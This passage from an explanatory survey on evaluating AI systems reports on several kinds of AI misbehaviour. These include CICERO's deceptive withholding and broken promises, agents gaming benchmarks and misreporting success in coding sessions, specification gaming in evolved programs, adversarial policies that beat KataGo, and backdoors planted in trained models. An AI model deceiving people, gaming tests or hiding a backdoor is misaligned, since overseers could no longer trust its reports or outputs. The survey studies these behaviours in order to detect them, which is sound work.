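By this measure CICERO was more reliable than people. But it sent almost twice as many messages per player, so the difference nearly disappears when counted per game. CICERO broke about 1.3 commitments per game, and a human player broke about 1.4. These numbers are rough, because only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real. The detector also missed cases such as a false agreement to form an alliance, and it could not count information that a player left out.

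People's impressions were quite different from these counts. They marked 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages as lies, but only 7.1 percent of other people's. However, they were poor judges, correctly identifying only five lies among the messages that people sent each other.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that general language models playing the same game broke between 35.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 percent (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures are not comparable with the much lower ones from Wongkamjan and colleagues, who divided by all messages, most of which promise nothing.

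### Is "deception" the right word?

People usually call a statement a lie if the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to believe it. It is unclear whether CICERO believed or wanted anything. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition requires the listener to have beliefs, but not the system. It also excludes occasional mistakes, because they are not systematic.

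Park and colleagues also argue that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals. They rely on functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by its role in producing behaviour, not by what it is made of. On this view, if crediting a system with a goal is the best way to predict what it will say, that is evidence that it has the goal. They acknowledge that under other theories, a system would also need something more, such as a particular kind of internal representation. Their practical argument does not depend on which theory is right, because a system that gives people false beliefs can harm them whatever is going on inside it.

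Biologists already use the word "deception" for animals without settling what the animals think, and a later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on their work. Some readers will find it odd that the broad definition covers Ofria's organisms, since nobody would say that they meant to deceive him. They qualify because they systematically gave him a false belief about their replication rates, and selection favoured them for it.

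Anyone who wants a stricter definition of deception should say what else it would predict. The most useful answer is flexibility. Ofria's organisms got round his new test only through further mutation and selection, but a system that models what its audience believes might immediately find a new way to mislead them. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* makes a similar distinction, between deception learned by trial and error and deception aimed at another agent's reasoning. It gives CICERO as an example of hiding information without an explicit model of the opponent. That seems too simple, because CICERO's filter did predict how each player would respond to a message, though it did not account for how the message would affect the relationship in later turns.

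When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can look there for evidence of intent. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) took 20,428 cases in which a model announced one action and chose another, and used a language model to score the reasoning from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the model never mentions the announcement in its reasoning, and a score of 5 means it reasons strategically, for example by noting that nobody will be able to see the deviation. This method can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

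"Deception" is therefore a fair description of CICERO's habit of withholding its attack plans, which was systematic and helped it win. The word may also fit the North Sea promise. It fits the girlfriend remark least well, even though that was the most obvious falsehood, because the remark was a single instance and there is no evidence that training to win produced it. The language model had learned from human conversations, in which people make such excuses. These distinctions matter for repairs, because a better check on messages might stop the false excuse, but CICERO would continue to hide its plans as long as a filter rewarded it for doing so.

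### Comparing the score with the real outcome

An examiner looking for gaming needs a measure of success that isn't used in training. The examiner saves copies of the system at intervals, measures both the score and the real outcome for each copy, and looks for a point where the score keeps rising but the outcome stalls or gets worse. In CoastRunners, recording how often the boat finished the race would have revealed the gaming.

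Christiano and colleagues could make the comparison in Atari games because they had hidden the true game score from the agent. In one experiment they collected preference comparisons only at the start of training. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Collecting comparisons throughout training works better because the reward model then also learns from the agent's new behaviour. *Reward hacking* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2025) provides simulations with misspecified rewards for tasks closer to those of real narrow systems, including traffic control and blood glucose monitoring.

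The second measure can also have a loophole. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers instead of jumping. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. The creatures with those scores stood on a long pole, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

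The score may also stop matching the real outcome too early for anyone to see a trend. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and expected slow progress, but solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing. In such cases, the only warning is that the result looks too good. For many jobs, the real outcome takes years to appear, or nobody records it.

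### Watching whole runs

Krcah discovered the trick with the pole only by watching the creatures, because the numbers looked like success. In another project, a program that repairs faulty software suddenly produced many solutions with perfect scores, but when the researchers inspected them, the repaired programs were still broken. One had deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring function gave every program full marks when those files were missing.

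*BenchShield* (2026) examined 314 runs in which AI agents gamed a benchmark, and found that agents do legitimate work before they exploit a weakness. Scanning the starting conditions and checking the final answer both miss this, so auditors also need to look at the steps in between.

Few organisations can have people read thousands of long transcripts, so language models now do much of the reading. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used them to review 3,810 runs that had passed a benchmark's tests. One model judged whether the agent had earned the pass, and a second challenged the verdict. Confirming a violation required evidence that the agent had knowingly used an exploit and that the exploit had affected its grade. Two of the researchers also judged 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on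 all 31. These were presumably the clearer cases, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the automated verdicts are on harder ones.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to review transcripts for cheating but warns that its own review tool may miss cases. Some gaming is invisible to any observer, like the signal in CycleGAN's maps. Watching a system is least reliable when it was trained on the approval of people who had the same view as the examiner, as the robot hand was. The examiner then needs another source of evidence, such as a second camera or a sensor that measures whether the hand is holding anything.

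### Changing the test

A system can adapt to any feature that sets the test apart from real use, so an examiner should remove or vary such features. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted simulated animals to learn which objects were safe to eat. Some of the best performers ignored the objects almost completely, because food and poison always alternated and they could eat every second object. Randomising the order solved the problem. Similarly, Chu and colleagues added noise to the maps, which disrupted the hidden channel but left the visible content alone.

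Ofria's experience shows that a single test with random inputs cannot reliably catch a system that misbehaves at random. Repeating the test helps if the behaviour is frequent. An organism that performs a forbidden task half the time would pass ten independent tests in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, but one that performs it 1 percent of the time would pass all ten in about 90 percent of attempts. To catch rare behaviour, the examiner has to monitor the system where it actually operates, as Ofria eventually did.

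### Rewarding the search for exploits

An examiner can also pay people, or train another system, to achieve a high score without doing the job. Each success reveals a loophole that developers can close before they train or test the real system. Luo and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind on 1,968 benchmark tasks. An attacking system could exploit 16 percent of them using only the task description. Another system then strengthened the tests, and a third confirmed that legitimate solutions still passed. On one benchmark, this cut the attacker's success rate from 62 percent to zero.

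Closing one loophole may not be enough. In SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that asks agents to fix real software, many agents found the reference solution in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues found that after they blocked one route to protected information in their own repairs, an agent could still reach it by another. They therefore replayed the original exploit, ran new agents on the repaired task and reviewed every pass again. None of the new attempts reached the protected information after the final repairs, but the researchers tested this in only three case studies.

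Examiners can also plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds them to 89 computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent exploits one. This clearly shows whether an agent will exploit a known loophole, but it cannot reveal unknown ones. A search for exploits is also limited by the searcher's ability, so if it finds nothing, a more capable system may still find one later.

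### How common gaming is in current models

Measurements from late 2026 show that current general models still game their tests, at rates that depend heavily on the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed gaming in 24 percent of the tasks they compared for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 73 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 11 percent for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, Fable 5 gamed only about 1.5 percent of tasks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, seven somewhat older agents took them in 20.8 to 76.1 percent of runs, and a prompt stressing valid methods reduced the rate by only about 6 percentage points. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no gaming on a set of competition mathematics problems, which offered little opportunity for it. *Measuring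 coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents in ordinary use seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of 8,600 coding sessions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling such figures into one rate, because each depends on the task, on what the agent could inspect and on how the researchers defined gaming.

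## Measuring what happens when people act on the output

A model can predict the right quantity from sound evidence and still harm people, because its users act on what it predicts. If doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients predicted to do poorly, more of those patients will die. This is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that changes decisions so that the predicted outcome becomes more likely. By contrast, if hospitals had followed the asthma rule and sent asthmatics home, more of them would have died than the model predicted, and its accuracy would have fallen. A self-fulfilling prediction is harder to notice, because the model can look more accurate once it starts doing harm.

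### A harmful model whose accuracy rises

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that offers radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so patients with them get low predictions and lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues treating those who don't.

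To illustrate the effect on accuracy, suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When it gives everyone radiotherapy, 40 patients with fast-growing tumours and 60 with slow-growing ones survive, and the model predicts exactly these rates. The centre then withholds radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20 of them survive, while survival among the others stays at 60.

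The AUC compares each survivor with each patient who died. Before the change, 100 survivors and 100 deaths make 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 3,600 of them correctly (60 survivors with slow tumours × 60 deaths with fast ones), and 4,800 are ties. Afterwards, 80 survivors and 120 deaths make 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 of these correctly, and 4,000 are ties.

AUC before = (3,600 + ½ × 4,800) ÷ 10,000 = 0.60

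AUC after = (4,800 + ½ × 4,000) ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.71

Twenty more people have died, and the model now distinguishes survivors from non-survivors more accurately. Staff who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model's introduction had gone well.

### When a policy is harmful and looks successful

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups according to one feature x, such as fast or slow tumour growth. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome, f(x), is above a threshold λ. If the outcome is a good one, such as survival, the new policy harms a group when

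p_f(survival | x) < p₀(survival | x)

where p₀ is the group's survival rate under the old policy and p_f its rate under the new one. Withdrawing a treatment satisfies this condition whenever the treatment helped that group, and adding one satisfies it whenever the treatment hurts the group. The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after its introduction. When doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment helps both groups at least a little, the model is always self-fulfilling.

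Neither condition involves the model's accuracy on the original records, so high accuracy there, even on patients from another hospital, gives no assurance that the policy will help.

Because only one group's treatment changes, a rise in AUC means the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. Whether that is good or bad depends on which group's outcomes changed. The table gives the proven results for each case.

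| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row includes a common case in which a model helps patients and its measured accuracy falls as a result. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors use a model to find the high-risk patients and give them a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. If a hospital withdrew the model because of its lower AUC,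 patients would lose this benefit.

The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is partly meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The researchers do not show that the score has harmed anyone, but in simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

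The proofs cover only the case with two groups, a fixed threshold, and an earlier policy that was the same for everyone. In practice, doctors treat some patients and not others, and the mix of patients changes over time. The researchers therefore offer the table for looking back at a model that a hospital introduced without a proper evaluation, and advise against relying on it for new models.

### Why calibration does not solve the problem

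In the radiotherapy example, calibration does change. The model predicts that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20 percent do. Calibration might therefore seem a better thing to monitor.

But good calibration is not a sign of a useful model either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was well calibrated on the old records remains so after its introduction only if, for every group,

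the treatment did not change, or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome

If a prediction leads to better treatment, the outcome improves and the prediction turns out to be wrong. A model that is equally well calibrated before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing that matters to patients. The heart attack model should become badly calibrated, because it predicted 30 heart attacks among the high-risk patients and doctors prevented half of them.

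Miscalibration therefore shows that something has changed, but the cause could be the new policy, sicker patients or a different way of recording outcomes. A developer who sees it will often retrain the model on recent data, which would make matters worse here. The retrained radiotherapy model would predict 20 percent survival for fast-growing tumours, which is now correct. It would have good calibration and an AUC of 0.71, and the centre would keep withholding treatment. The new records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so nobody could learn from them that the treatment had worked.

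According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which would not protect patients in such a case.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the system

To find out how the system affects patients, an examiner needs to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors do not. Comparing outcomes before and after doctors start using the system gives weaker evidence, because a new drug or a bad winter could also explain the difference.

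Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly selects the doctors or hospitals that get the system. Randomising individual patients is less suitable, because a doctor who has seen the model's predictions for some patients may begin to treat the others differently.

Such trials can be large. In the radiotherapy example, overall survival falls from 50 to 40 percent. A trial that randomised individuals would need about 385 patients in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Randomising by doctor multiplies the number by

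1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how alike the outcomes of one doctor's patients are. With 20 patients per doctor and ρ = 0.05, the trial needs about 750 in each arm.

The examiner can get by with far fewer patients by running the model silently for the doctors who do not have access to it, recording which of their patients would have lost treatment, and comparing those patients with the ones who did lose it. Survival is 40 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second. Detecting that difference takes about 80 such patients in each arm, before the adjustment for doctors.

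If an organisation has already decided to introduce the system everywhere, it can still do so in stages and draw lots for the order of the sites. In any month, it can then compare the sites that have the system with those still waiting, and a bad winter affects both. This works only if outcomes appear quickly compared with the length of each stage. Measuring six-month survival would need stages of well over six months.

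Developers can also avoid the problem earlier by predicting what would happen under each treatment, as van Geloven and colleagues recommend. This requires either large randomised trials of the treatment or records that include every factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. The pneumonia records met neither condition for treatment at home.

### Pricing algorithms that learned not to compete

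Some harms appear only when several systems interact. A developer would probably test a shop's pricing algorithm against a fixed set of competitors' prices, and it may do nothing objectionable in that test. But when the competitors also use algorithms, each algorithm learns partly from the prices the others set.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this in a simulated market with two firms selling similar products. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. An action was one of 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices the two firms had charged in the previous period. The table therefore had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After charging price a in situation s, the algorithm updated that cell:

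new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the value of the best price available there. The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to the price with the highest value in their tables. They started with no information about the market and could communicate only through their prices.

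The researchers measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they charge what a single monopolist would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, Δ lay between 70 and 90 percent. In the setting they examined most closely it averaged 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

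High prices alone do not prove collusion, since badly trained algorithms might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. Economists use the word only for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues waited until the algorithms had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its own price. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second algorithm dropped its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut reduced the future profits of the firm that made it, typically by 3 to 4 percent.

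Two controls support this reading. Algorithms with no memory of past prices can't punish rivals, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Punishment matters less to algorithms that give little weight to future profits, and their Δ fell to 16 percent when δ was 0.35. Up to 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding to the 15 available prices.

### Would this happen in a real market?

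Training time is the most obvious difficulty. With mid-range settings, the algorithms needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years if a firm changed its price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that profits begin to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first.

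They tested the second reply by pairing trained algorithms with new partners. Cooperation collapsed, and Δ dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, so the algorithms had mostly learned how to deal with one particular opponent. Δ then recovered to nearly its former level in less than a tenth of the original time. Training in advance would therefore shorten the learning process considerably but not eliminate it.

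The simulated market was also simpler than a real one. When another firm entered and left at random, Δ fell below 60 percent, and the punishments were so mild that a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. The firms all used the same kind of algorithm, and the study did not include lasting changes in a single firm's costs. Such changes would make it hard for a rival to tell a price cut that undermines cooperation from one that reflects lower costs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of markets in which different language models set prices, notes that most research on collusion still covers only two firms, although collusion is harder to sustain among many.

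More recent work suggests that high prices can arise from something simpler than punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) analyses firms that repeatedly estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, then choose the price that looks best. This is a much more ordinary way to set prices than Q-learning. The estimate is misspecified because each firm leaves out its rival.

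A small example shows how this raises prices. Each of two firms has no costs and sells

100 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

units. If both understand this, they compete until each charges about 33 and earns about 2,200. Now suppose their prices have always moved up and down together. When a firm raises its price by 1, its rival does too, so the firm loses only 1 sale and not 2. It concludes that it sells 100 minus its own price, and that its best price is 50. That is exactly what a monopolist owning both firms would charge, and each firm earns 2,500. Either could do better by dropping to 37.5, but neither has the data to see it.

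Researchers disagree about how easily firms' prices come to move together. Earlier studies found that this happens only if something links the firms, such as experimenting with prices at the same time or copying each other, and that otherwise prices return to the competitive level. The 2026 analysis finds that the link can emerge from the process itself, even when the firms experiment independently.

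Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, suggest that competition authorities run pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that keep prices high by retaliating when a rival cuts its price. That test would catch the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but not firms that misjudge demand, because they do not retaliate. So an examiner should also run several copies of the system against each other, and against competing products, and compare the resulting prices with the competitive level, which is known in a simulation.

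### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to disclose their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that stations with local competitors earned higher margins after adopting the software, but stations with no competitor nearby did not. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it.

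Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain that the team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. If at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software reached the market.

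Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted, since head offices probably help their stations pay for new technology. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 percent higher where every station had adopted than where none had. A margin is only a small part of the price at the pump. If it is 10 cents a litre, a 40 percent rise costs drivers 4 cents a litre.

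If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. The stations' behaviour also suggests this. Where all the competing stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Drivers gain little from a cut that ends within minutes, and the station that makes it gains even less.

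A brand that rolled out the software may have changed other things in the same year, and the software's estimated effect would then include the effects of those changes. The study also doesn't show whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier's product. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated their prices using the data it collected, which is different from independent algorithms learning to cooperate. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any company in the market behaved anticompetitively.

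### Lawsuits and new laws

Competition law generally treats collusion as illegal only when firms have agreed to it, and firms whose algorithms learn to keep prices high have made no agreement. Most legal action so far has therefore concerned the other mechanism, in which competitors share a supplier. The main American case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants alleged that it enabled about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators to collude. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. RealPage had separately settled a federal antitrust investigation by late 2025.

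Under amendments to California's antitrust law that took effect in January 2026, companies can be liable for coercing others to adopt prices that a common pricing algorithm recommends, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is "common" if it has two or more users and draws on competitors' data. If two shops each trained their own algorithm, neither algorithm would meet this definition, so the rule does not cover the behaviour that Calvano and colleagues discovered.

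New York went further for housing in December 2025, becoming the first state to ban setting rents with such algorithms. Its law covers software that performs a "coordinating function" among landlords. RealPage sued, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech, and on September 29, 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked part of the law. As Devlin reports in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, the court held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them. It also called its decision a "close call". New York has asked the court to reconsider.

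Critics think such laws do more harm than good. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, argue that companies are left unsure what they may do when rules are vague and differ from place to place. A test of outcomes would be less vague, but regulators would have to know what rents would have been without the software. Hospitals need the same comparison and seldom make it.

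### Feeds that people use but do not prefer

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, have both problems. Most rank items by predicted *engagement*, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Engagement is a proxy label for what users value, and the ranking influences the engagement that the system later learns from.

Suppose readers click on the first post in a feed 10 percent of the time and the second 5 percent of the time, and a platform happens to put post A above an equally interesting post B. After 1,000 readers, A has 100 clicks and B has 50, so A seems to have deserved its place. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) tested for this by showing 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts in different arrangements, and found that rank itself affects what people engage with. A platform can measure the effect by swapping the order for a random share of readers.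 Without such a test, high accuracy in predicting clicks may partly reflect the platform's own earlier choices.

The loop can also change what people see over time. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) models how a ranking and its users respond to each other. One experiment tested the model's assumptions about behaviour. In another, the researchers controlled how the ranking worked and found that rewarding engagement and personalising the results together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. Controlled experiments like these are good evidence of what causes the effect, but weaker evidence of how large it is on a real platform, where people follow friends and come for many things besides politics.

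In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for users with the posts the same users would have seen in chronological order, and asked them about both. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards. The ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected for them.

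One remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues tried this, the selection contained less angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's existing views. Measuring only satisfaction, or only hostility, would not have revealed this possible increase.

A smaller study looked at why people engage with posts they do not value. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, surveyed and interviewed 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. They said they wanted high-quality news, but in a mock feed they often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings company NewsGuard considers unreliable. The researchers then asked them to build a feed for an imaginary person, hoping this would make them less inclined to give answers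 that made them look good. The participants rated the feeds they had built as more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and these feeds also had more reliable sources.

The twenty participants judged their own work, so their judgements were probably generous. The researchers also excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so the interviews can't show how common the gap is. It may be common, though, because only four of the 38 people who passed the other screening checks showed no gap.

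The participants balanced accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance to the imaginary person, rather than filling their feeds with serious news alone. Their choices do not support a simple version of the argument that clicks are the more accurate measure because people like to claim better taste than they have. Neither a click nor a rating of a single post records this kind of judgement about a whole feed. A platform could measure it by randomly assigning users to different rankings and asking them some weeks later how satisfied they are with their feeds.

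## Testing for hostile inputs, planted triggers and reversed use

A system that serves its ordinary users well may still fail when someone tries to make it fail. An attacker can search for inputs that it handles badly, and a dishonest supplier can plant a secret trigger during training. A user can also take a system built to avoid harm and make it look for harmful things instead. Held-out tests seldom reveal these problems, because people rarely produce the necessary inputs or instructions by accident.

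### Inputs chosen to cause failure

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's output. For a classifier h and an input x, it is a second input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

where ε limits the size of the change, so that the right answer stays the same.

Adding random noise to inputs is a poor way to test whether a model is vulnerable to hostile ones. Suppose a model's score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and an examiner randomly raises or lowers every pixel by 0.01. Most of the changes cancel, so the score typically moves by about 1. An attacker who chooses the changes so that they all push the score the same way moves it by 100. The examiner could try thousands of random changes without seeing a shift of even 10.

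Developers have proposed many defences. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of robustness certificates, argues that these defences mostly counter specific attacks and give little protection against others, so attackers and defenders keep overtaking each other.

### A weak player that beats superhuman programs

The board game Go seems a good place to look for a system without this weakness, because the best programs far surpass humans, they learn by trying to beat copies of themselves, and an opponent can make only legal moves. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

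Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program meant to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go system. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

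The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search. Training it took 0.13 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The attack relied on a scoring rule for computer Go, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. The researchers then attacked the repaired program with a second adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

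Allowing KataGo to search more helped, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the second adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

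The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* describes a 2026 match against KataGo in which the world's strongest player received two stones and extra time to make the match roughly even.

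Two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but people have beaten both programs by playing the same strategy themselves.

### How well the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08 percent of its training games to start from positions where the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, a new KataGo network won all 50 games against the old adversary while searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the trick.

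Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks that had received more of this training. They also built their own defence through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo learned to resist it. The table includes the earlier result for comparison.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate after new training | Positions KataGo searched per move |
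|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

After the nine rounds, the program could beat all the attackers it had trained against. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended program. It also used a ring, in a shape that the program had not learned to handle.

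As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, with a vision transformer. It also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design was not the cause. They suspect the cause is training only against copies of itself. In the discussion of *Beyond the board*, KataGo's developer explains that the number of different ring fights is combinatorially large. Practising some of them therefore leaves many others unpractised, although human players easily see what they have in common.

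The defences did make attacks harder, as attackers needed more training for each percentage point of success. Wang and colleagues think that if KataGo practised much more against attackers, exploiting it might eventually take too much training to be practical. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they do not show how easily an attacker could beat the networks of late 2026.

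### Average skill and hostile opponents

A held-out test estimates a system's expected loss on ordinary cases, but a hostile opponent looks for its worst loss:

worst loss = max ℓ(x), over every x an attacker can produce

where ℓ(x) is the loss on input x.

Suppose a program misplays one position in a million. Its record against ordinary players will be almost perfect, but an opponent who can steer every game into that position will always win. KataGo's record against strong players was a good guide to how it would do against the next strong player, but a very poor guide to how it would do against an opponent trained to exploit it. Making KataGo stronger with deeper search did reduce its losses to such opponents.

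This matters more for other narrow systems when someone gains from their failures. A patient has little reason to fool a model that reads their X-ray, but someone committing fraud profits whenever a fraud detector misses it.

An examiner can test for the weakness by training an attacker against a frozen copy of the system and recording how often the attacker succeeds and how much compute its training took. Tseng and colleagues suggest three standards for judging the result: the system should not make disastrous mistakes that a human would avoid, an attacker should take a lot of compute to train, and extra thinking time should help the system overcome its weaknesses. The examiner needs to run a new round of attacks after each repair, as with a repaired benchmark.

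### Planted triggers

A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

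Write the model as h̃, with an output of +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Given the key, the company can turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

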